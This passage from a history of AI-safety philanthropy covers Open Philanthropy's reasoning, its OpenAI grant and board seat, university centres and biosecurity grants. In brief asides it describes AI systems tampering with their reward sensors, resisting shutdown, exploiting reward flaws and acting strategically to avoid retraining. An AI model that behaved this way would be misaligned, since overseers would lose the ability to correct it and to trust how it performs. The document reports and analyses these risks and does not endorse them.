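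The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, offered much more secure funding. In December 2015 Cambridge announced that the trust would give £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Huw Price, a co-founder of the existential-risk centre, became its director. The new centre would receive about as much each year as the joint strategy centre had received in total. A ten-year grant lets a university offer posts lasting several years and support doctoral students until they finish. The centre also studied the nearer-term effects of AI, so only part of the £10 million counts as funding for existential-risk work.

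### The second round and OpenAI

The institute's second competition was smaller and narrower, focusing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In July 2018 the institute gave $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The new focus may have discouraged relabelling, since routine work on software reliability would no longer obviously qualify. Some winners studied how to avoid a dangerous race between research groups, and others studied how several AI systems might learn to work together.

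Interest remained strong in the second round. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists 181 teams asking for a total of $47 million, so about one in eighteen succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015. The two rounds account for about $8 million of Musk's $10 million.

By then Musk had put more money into a different approach. In December 2015, five months after the first awards, he and the investor Sam Altman helped launch OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would build advanced AI itself and publish its research. OpenAI later said Musk gave it less than $45 million in total, and Open Philanthropy also gave it money in 2017. OpenAI's plan was close to the Singularity Institute's original one, though OpenAI had far more money and well-known researchers. A laboratory could also provide safety researchers with a salary and large computers, which a $50,000 grant could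 not.

### What became of the grantees

Paul Christiano, who received $50,000 to study how a machine might do what its operator would have told it to do, later joined OpenAI. He then left and founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group that Timelines Wiki dates to 2021. Long Ouyang's project was about programs that work out what a user means from a few examples. He also joined OpenAI and was the lead author of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

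These careers are weak evidence that the competition made a difference. Russell and Christiano were interested in the subject before 2015, and all three men later relied on other sources of money. The smallest awards barely lasted long enough to affect a career. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, said that $49,310 from the competition and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would fund one part-time researcher at her forecasting project until September 2016. The project survived, but it needed new donors.

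The competition was better at making the subject respectable. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when he won his grant, Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and both publicly welcomed the programme. Their support could help a young researcher persuade a supervisor who thought AI safety was science fiction, in a way that MIRI's advocacy could not have.

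The Future of Life Institute had no comparable means of keeping people in the field. Its *Grants Timeline* (2015) set the end of the multi-year grants at 31 August 2018, five weeks after the second round's results. That round made ten awards, enough to renew just over a quarter of the original 37, and only two went to earlier winners, Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford. Even the three-year grants were formally a series of one-year grants, which some recipients found made hiring harder to plan. Professors with permanent jobs could return to their old subjects when the money ran out, but a student who had started a five-year doctorate on AI safety in 2015 would have had two years left.

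## 2012 to 2016: how Open Philanthropy decided to fund the field

A student who began a doctorate on AI safety in 2015 needed funding that would last into 2020, and Open Philanthropy had enough money to provide it. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had argued in 2012 that donors would help the field's oldest institute more by withholding money than by giving it, but by May 2016 he was calling the field an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist.

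### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007. It looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could expand, mostly in international aid. In early 2011 they began to think about ideas that could not meet those criteria, and that September they announced GiveWell Labs, which would consider any giving opportunity in any sector.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started their foundation, Good Ventures, in the same year. The encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving* credits Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* with inspiring them. They became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their money. Tuna left her job as a journalist at the *Wall Street Journal* to work on philanthropy full-time. Good Ventures had a fortune to give away, so it partnered with GiveWell, whose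 staff investigated where money should go. In 2014 the two organisations named their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Open Philanthropy changed its name again in November 2025, to Coefficient Giving, and announced that it wanted to work with many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Other donors provided over $100 million of the money it directed in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. It turned its programmes into funds that outsiders could join, and chose the word "coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with.

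While Open Philanthropy was deciding about AI, it deliberately gave a few people great influence over which causes it chose, as Karnofsky explains in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). His opinion of AI risk therefore mattered far more than one employee's would at most foundations.

### The case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first heard the arguments about AI in 2007 from people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. He enjoyed them but felt unqualified to judge them. In a post about the Singularity Summit (GiveWell, 2010), he accepted that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

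In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised the institute's plan to build a superintelligent machine with "Friendly" goals, or at least to supply the theory for one (Karnofsky, 2012). Even if the institute's staff had a formal argument that their machine was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if they switched the machine on. He argued that a small mistake in the goals, or in the machine's picture of the world, might be fatal, and that nobody could test the theory first.

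Karnofsky thought there was a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent, by contrast, works out the best action and then carries it out. He argued that any program that scores its options before acting could simply display the scores and stop. Nearly all existing software could run this way, yet the institute had published almost nothing on the idea. He thought the institute's work would probably have no effect, but that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk of extinction.

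Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. He cited its few achievements, the 2009 theft and its supporters' belief, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He wasn't even sure that Peter Thiel agreed with its views, and suspected that Thiel gave because he liked the Summit or ambitious technology in general.

Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising an enormous but implausible reward. He noted that Vassar and Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the argument too.

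But he still considered reducing global catastrophic risks, including extinction, a promising area, and suggested that committed donors put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could make grants later. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and largely conceded, replying that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had not yet clearly explained.

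### Why the experts' silence stopped counting against the cause

Karnofsky had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if computer scientists ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in the question, or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious.

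GiveWell's staff began a short investigation of AI risk in January 2014. *Superintelligence* came out later that year, and its reception surprised Karnofsky. He had skimmed the book beforehand and found much the same message as the institute's, more carefully put, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak to him. None of the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that he had been wrong to guess that strong, unpublished counterarguments existed, though he did not take the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

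Progress in AI had also weakened his technical objection. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, which makes it an agent from the start. Deep learning produces systems whose reasoning is very hard to follow. A transparent tool might therefore be harder to build than an agent, contrary to what he had supposed in 2012.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a "shallow overview" published in August 2015, shows how far its reading of the experts had shifted. GiveWell saw a reason to take the danger seriously if the letter's signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. It saw a reason to prepare even if they had signed without thinking about it, because the people best placed to examine the danger would then be neglecting it. In 2012 Karnofsky had counted the same neglect against the institute.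 The reversal is defensible, since GiveWell had since asked senior computer scientists for good rebuttals and found none that convinced it. But now only a detailed rebuttal from experts could count against the cause, and few experts had any reason to write one.

Karnofsky's opinion of effective altruists rose over the same period. According to Open Philanthropy's published account, he came to see their early concern about AI as a real insight, which made him trust them more and, in turn, made him more willing to believe their arguments about AI. Because these two judgements supported each other, they are weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky believed that his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence, though it is hard for anyone to judge such influences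 on themselves.

### The argument of May 2016

Open Philanthropy compared causes by how much was at stake (importance), how little others were doing (neglectedness) and how much a funder could achieve (tractability). Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in two posts in May 2016.

The case for the field's importance rested on a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Machines that could do most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, would probably qualify, and so might a system that excelled at scientific research but was poor at everything else. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was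 fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support an estimate of at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent.

Karnofsky found surveys of experts only mildly helpful. In the one he thought best, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that most of these answers were quick guesses, and that people who liked to discuss the subject might also be the most optimistic about progress.

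Karnofsky relied more on three young researchers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they were listing the kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet reproduce. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined personal estimates pointed to a chance of at least 10 per cent. Recent results made this easier to believe. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with 5.1 per cent for a trained human. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't expect to convince readers, because most of his evidence came from conversations that nobody had written up.

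In the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky used the forecast to argue for spending. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but worried that terrorists or governments might misuse it and that a system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think such an accident was likely, but he thought the stakes were so high that AI outweighed every American policy issue Open Philanthropy had examined, even after discounting for the forecast's 10 per cent probability.

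Open Philanthropy had hired Daniel Dewey in 2015 to survey the field so that it could judge how neglected the work was. GiveWell had already listed five organisations working on AI risk. Only MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute were old enough to have figures, which were still roughly $1 million a year each. Karnofsky had worried that the book and Elon Musk's $10 million might convince other donors as they had convinced him, and that the cause would then no longer be neglected. A year later Musk was focusing on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Government funders were interested but seemed heavily constrained.

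His biggest doubt had been whether the problem was tractable. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then researchers might use methods so different that early safety work would be useless. The forecast weakened this objection, because the methods of the time were more likely to matter if the technology arrived within 20 years. Conversations with researchers also persuaded him that they could start on specific problems. For example, a program that learns to maximise a score might one day discover that it can alter the sensor that reports the score and stop people from switching the program off. It could pass every earlier test because it had not yet been able to do this. Researchers could look for training methods that avoid this problem without having a superintelligent machine.

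Karnofsky added that grants would increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about AI risk, even if their first projects produced nothing useful. He may well have been right, and this gave Open Philanthropy a reason to enter the field. But the same argument could support almost any competent research group, so it was little help in choosing among applicants.

### Hits-based giving

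A month earlier, Karnofsky (2016) had told readers of *Hits-based giving* to expect most of Open Philanthropy's boldest grants to fail. GiveWell's followers were used to recommendations backed by strong evidence, so he explained the difference with two imaginary grants of $1 million.

| Grant | Chance of success | Deaths prevented if it succeeds | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 100% | 500 | 500 |
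| Risky | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |

Open Philanthropy would consider the two grants equally good. If the risky grant could prevent 6,000 deaths, its expected value would rise to 600 deaths prevented, and Open Philanthropy would prefer it even though it would still have a 90% chance of failing. Karnofsky thought a few philanthropists had achieved enough to make up for many failures. Katharine McCormick, for instance, was by one account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

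Such cases show that hits happen, but not how often. Karnofsky acknowledged that people remember successes and forget failures. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get* (December 2016), Wildeford proposed a study to estimate how often hits happen and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

The answer matters because a funder can learn very little from its own failures. Suppose it makes ten unrelated grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. All ten will fail about 35 per cent of the time. If the true chance is only 2 per cent, all ten will fail about 82 per cent of the time, and each grant in the example will prevent 100 deaths in expectation, a fifth of what the funder believed. The funder therefore can't tell from ten failures whether its judgement was sound. In AI safety, it might also take decades to tell whether a grant had succeeded.

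### Why staff time was scarcer than money

Karnofsky called AI the year's biggest bet, but he meant a bet of senior staff time, not necessarily money. There were few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his team could assess quickly. Before it could fund much else, the team had to learn which technical problems mattered and who could work on them, and win the trust of leading researchers. Another $1 million from Good Ventures would not have sped up that work.

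Over a couple of months, Open Philanthropy's staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. They held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Karnofsky normally preferred causes that already had good projects to fund, because they took less of his team's time. He made an exception for AI because he hoped a year of preparation would lead to much better grants later.

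### Doubts and replies

Karnofsky listed his reservations. His forecast might be wrong, and planning for such a distant technology might be futile. Preventing catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy, or the big AI companies might do all the useful work themselves. He also feared that publicity would lead to clumsy regulation, which he thought would be unhelpful or even harmful at that stage. Paying people to study misuse, he worried, would give them a reason to seek attention. But he thought governments might step in too early anyway, and that credible analysts could advise them against it.

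Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had compared working to prevent evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some kinds of AI might be centuries away, but he had found no systematic argument for Ng's view and preferred surveys to brief public remarks. His reply was rather weak, because he explained later in the same post why he distrusted the surveys too.

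Others reminded Karnofsky that AI researchers had a history of false alarms. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, studied old forecasts. Karnofsky concluded from this work that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one early period but fairly cautious since the 1970s. He conceded that there was a substantial chance his team would have believed the early, over-optimistic forecasts.

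Karnofsky also had to explain why his argument was not the Pascal's Mugging he had rejected in 2012. He answered that 10 per cent was not a tiny probability, and that his investigation could have produced a lower one. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5 per cent chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. But a grant's chance of preventing a catastrophe depends on more than whether a technology arrives. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology arrives, a 10 per cent chance that it then causes a catastrophe unless someone does more to prevent it, and a one in a thousand chance that a particular grant prevents it. The grant's chance of success is then one in 100,000. That may still be well worth funding, but the last two numbers are guesses, and Karnofsky had mostly investigated the first.

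He took the danger of an echo chamber seriously but would not put avoiding it above everything else. If a few projects account for most of a funder's impact, he argued, a rule against funding friends' ideas could exclude the best of them. Open Philanthropy would instead disclose such ties to the people making the decision, look for opposing arguments and consult staff without personal connections. The 25 conversations were partly a way to look for opposing arguments. His team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few well-known researchers it suspected were sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards people who agreed with the team.

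### The forecast ten years later

By 2026, half of the 20 years had passed and AI had not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but the forecast looks less extreme now than it did in 2016. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, reviewed it in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, shortly before the funder changed its name in 2025. They recalled that a 10 per cent chance by 2036 "felt very bold at the time" and suggested that the organisation's early views now seemed accurate or even conservative. Spending on AI data centres had passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave June 2033 as their median date for artificial general intelligence, which implies a better than even chance before Karnofsky's deadline, though artificial general intelligence and transformative AI are not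 quite the same thing.

Berger and Oehlsen were judging their own organisation, and opinion among forecasters can be wrong. Karnofsky's forecast is also hard to refute, because an outcome with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. His account of the technical problem is easier to check. By 2025 AI agents could operate a computer without supervision for some tasks, so developers had not kept to the non-agent tools he recommended in 2012. Researchers had also seen systems exploit flaws in their reward signals and act strategically to avoid retraining, even in fairly simple settings. In 2016 he had thought that a system might have to be quite sophisticated before it tampered with its reward.

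The funder's view of regulation changed more than its view of the danger. In 2015 GiveWell called it premature to advocate regulating AI. Ten years later Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments had a crucial role and could already reduce the worst risks through many policies, though they remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

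## 2016 to 2019: Open Philanthropy as the largest funder

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million in general support for OpenAI, the non-profit laboratory that Musk and Altman had helped to launch fifteen months earlier. Open Philanthropy would pay $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement in reply. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on what it could achieve through the partnership than on what the money would buy.

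### The case for a board seat

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organisation outside universities and government that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, such a laboratory would probably have far more influence than a charity that studied the risks without building anything. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that would help it react to events to committing to one line of research.

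Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), basic research, and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy acknowledged it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement but expected new ones.

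Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, but it relied largely on its technical advisers, including these two, when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading laboratories. It also consulted other laboratories and safety groups, and the judgement turned out to be correct. The friendships were more likely to mislead Open Philanthropy about whether OpenAI's leaders shared its values and would listen to a director who disagreed with them.

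Open Philanthropy said it would review the partnership informally each year and in more depth after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two organizations still agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be contributing significantly to reducing those risks, or whether Karnofsky's involvement was visibly helping it become able to do so.

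### Hoffman's criticism

Some people thought the OpenAI board seat was a bargain, since the $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem, because if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of effective altruism's main funder. Someone new to AI safety would see the grant and assume that the people who knew the subject best approved of OpenAI.

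One commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the staff it wanted, so it was unclear why it would need an endorsement. Another pointed out that OpenAI might not yet have received the $1 billion it had been pledged, so $30 million might be a much larger share of the money available. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially expanding an organisation that increased the risk.

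The commenter was right about the pledges. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would make Open Philanthropy's share about a fifth of the total. KTVU's *Live updates* on Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI put his contribution at $38 million, compared with Open Philanthropy's $30 million. So the grant was large enough that it matters whether it sped up AI.

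Hoffman had dealt with that question in a longer essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research was a step towards superintelligence, a second strong laboratory would put pressure on DeepMind to hurry, and open publication would help groups that cared less about safety. If the research was not such a step, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and recruits away from the institutes that worked directly on the problem. Hoffman thought the second case was more likely. He noted that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI exceeded its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. Those came to roughly $9 million, far less than the OpenAI grant.

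The first case looks much closer to what happened, since OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable models in the world. But much of Hoffman's argument is an objection to OpenAI's existence, and OpenAI existed before the grant. Moskovitz later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI was effectively certain to have started without Open Philanthropy. He thought that without the grant it would probably have raised money and set up a for-profit company sooner, or that its other funders might have given more. He hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed progress.

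Moskovitz had reviewed correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky, though he was also defending a gift of his own money. His account is plausible but not quite conclusive, because expensive experiments often fail, and a laboratory with another $10 million a year can try more of them before it has to convince investors.

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explained why a risk of harm matters so much to a funder that expects most of its grants to fail. If a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that it does 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. If the chance of harm were 40 per cent, the expected benefit would be zero however high the stakes. The example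 was not about OpenAI, but Hoffman was in effect claiming that the chance of harm was at least that high, and the 2017 case for the OpenAI grant included no estimate of that chance.

### What followed at OpenAI

Within months of the grant, the non-profit that Karnofsky had joined was planning a very different structure. According to OpenAI's own timeline (OpenAI 2024), the organisation realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and that summer its leaders agreed with Musk that the next step was a for-profit company.

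In the autumn Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of the new company, and the other leaders refused. As Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, Altman later testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and then died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. He left the board in 2018. Open Philanthropy had hoped to influence decisions about who should control advanced AI, but the public record doesn't show what part, if any, Karnofsky played in them.

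OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to closing arguments in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That was more than 400 times the Open Philanthropy grant. Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky still had a vote on the board, but OpenAI no longer depended on philanthropic donors.

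The people closest to Open Philanthropy also left OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, gave up his board seat that year. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board a few months later. The three-year grant had already run out, and Open Philanthropy's list of its governance-related grants through 2020 includes no renewal.

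In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, later produced sworn testimony about how much the board had known. Toner described a pattern of leaving directors uninformed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who helped remove Altman, confirmed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

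These three witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and Musk runs a competing company. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The events the witnesses described happened after Karnofsky left the board, so they are not evidence about how he used his seat. But they weaken the general case for buying a board seat, because a director can oversee only what managers disclose, and even a majority that agreed to remove Altman could not make the decision last.

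OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company it is supposed to supervise.

Open Philanthropy's question about OpenAI's standing is the easiest of the three to answer, as OpenAI was still a leading laboratory. Agreement with its leaders seems not to have lasted, at least among the people who had connected the two organisations. It is much harder to say whether the partnership changed anything at OpenAI. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but added that a single director's influence is hard to establish and that legal reasons might prevent anyone from saying more. In a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky said that OpenAI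 had done a number of good things and set important precedents, though he accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. He was also wary of picking a favourite company and helping it race ahead.

### University centres

Open Philanthropy's other large grants built up institutions that did not develop frontier AI systems. The table compares several of these grants with the OpenAI grant.

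| Recipient | Year | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2017 | $16 million | 3 years | $5.3 million |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2018 | up to £13.3 million | 3 years | £4.4 million |
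| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million |

The $5.6 million for Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. The grant was about sixteen times what Russell had won in the Future of Life Institute's competition. Its five-year length probably mattered as much as its size, because it could cover a whole doctorate. The centre brought in well-established computer scientists from several universities. Open Philanthropy gave the centre a further $11.4 million in 2021, after the first grant had ended.

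In 2017 Open Philanthropy also funded machine-learning groups directly, with grants including $2.4 million for Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal and $1.3 million for Percy Liang's work at Stanford. These grants partly corrected the shortage of deep-learning researchers among the 2015 winners, but they carried the same risk of relabelling that Open Philanthropy had noticed in that competition. A larger grant doesn't remove that risk, although it can pay for a new researcher to work mainly on the new subject.

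### The Future of Humanity Institute's growth and closure

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute nearly $2 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018. If paid in full, the second grant would provide about five times the institute's 2014 budget every year. It funded work on AI and biosecurity, doctoral scholarships, and a programme that gave young researchers time to explore before choosing a topic. Bostrom had spent much of the institute's first decade putting together short-term academic grants, and now for the first time he had a funder that already accepted his reasons for the work.

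The institute closed on 16 April 2024, though not mainly for lack of money. In its closing statement, it described growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Researchers then left as their contracts ended or they found better prospects elsewhere. The AI governance group became an independent organisation in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

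In the university's defence, the institute had grown quickly, often wanted to hire and spend faster than a large university allows, and worked on subjects far from those of most philosophers. The freeze began more than two years before the scandal of January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. Open Philanthropy could support the institute's research, but it had no authority over the faculty that employed the researchers. Even a generous grant achieves less at a university institute, because the institute may need permission to spend it from people who do not share its aims.

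### Students

The AI Fellowship supported individual doctoral students in machine learning. In 2018 Open Philanthropy chose seven from more than 180 applicants and set aside about $1.1 million for them. For up to five years, each could receive a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and another $10,000 a year for research expenses such as travel and equipment. Because the funding was tied to the student, a fellow did not have to persuade a supervisor to spend a laboratory's grant on an unfashionable question.

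Open Philanthropy looked for fellows with academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. It didn't require them all to work on a narrow list of safety problems, which made the fellowship attractive to strong students who might have ignored a more restrictive offer. But many of them could have found other funding and might have done much the same research. The first class included Noam Brown, who had already helped build a program that beat leading professionals at poker. Support for someone at that stage is more likely to influence what he works on next than whether he becomes a researcher, and we can't measure that influence from a list of fellows.

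### Policy

Open Philanthropy's early policy grants were small and varied. According to its own list, in 2016 and 2017 it supported the economist Robin Hanson, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and several academics interested in governing AI. The $55 million grant to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), announced early in 2019, was much larger. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, it brought Open Philanthropy's total AI funding to more than $110 million, of which CSET and OpenAI together had received roughly three-quarters.

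The idea for CSET came from Jason Matheny, its first director, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Luke Muehlhauser, by then working on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, told Inside Philanthropy that officials in Washington wanted advice on AI but that little good advice was available. CSET would study the security effects of AI and other technologies and explain them to policymakers. Much of this work concerned present-day competition between countries, so an outsider would see only part of it as existential-risk research.

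Open Philanthropy had a historical model for such a grant. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a group to study what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country fell apart. The group briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced legislation to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. On this account, a modest research grant could have had an enormous return. But Open Philanthropy acknowledges in a footnote that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when they heard the briefing, so the foundations can claim only part of the credit.

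AI policy had no goal as clearly desirable as securing loose nuclear warheads. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether stricter regulation in America and Europe would make the world safer or shift development to countries with lower standards. It was also unsure whether faster AI progress would help or harm, so it preferred research, training and advice to campaigns for particular laws. That was sensible given its uncertainty, but advice is not neutral either. CSET analysts, for example, argued for controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China before the American government imposed sweeping restrictions in October 2022. Such controls may slow a dangerous competitor, but they may also make the two powers less willing to cooperate on safety.

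Open Philanthropy also had to guard against learning mainly from people it supported. When Muehlhauser explained to Inside Philanthropy why AI was worrying, he cited a paper by the national-security expert Richard Danzig, who had argued that technological superiority does not guarantee security. Open Philanthropy had funded Danzig's work in 2017 and 2018. His argument may be good, but a grantee's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from someone with nothing to gain.

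### Biosecurity

In biosecurity, Open Philanthropy could draw on an existing field with recognised experts. Its largest biosecurity grantee was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which advises governments on epidemics and biological weapons. The centre received $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, each over three years. The Sloan Foundation had ended its own biosecurity programme years earlier, and few private donors had taken its place. Open Philanthropy also invested $17.5 million in Sherlock Biosciences, a company developing fast tests for infections, hoping the tests would help doctors recognise an unfamiliar disease early.

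The centre used some of its funding to run exercises in which former officials and executives responded to an imaginary pandemic. It held the best known, Event 201, in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spread from animals to people and killed 65 million. The first cases of COVID-19 were reported about two months later. The organisers had chosen a realistic danger, but a one-day exercise could do little to repair supply chains or persuade governments to act.

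That month the centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative also published the Global Health Security Index, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. It ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world, but over the next two years the country's death toll from Covid-19 was among the highest, even allowing for its size. The index measured laboratories, plans and other resources, and was much less useful for predicting whether political leaders would use them well. Still, the pandemic was a major test of the biosecurity grantees' advice within three years, and Open Philanthropy had no comparable test of the advice it received on AI.

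### MIRI and the price of doubt

Open Philanthropy never became confident that MIRI's research was useful, yet it steadily gave the institute more money.

| Year | Grant | Term | Main reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong reservations about the research, balanced by MIRI's early role in the field and the chance that critics were wrong |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | A very positive outside review of one paper, and less worry about signalling |
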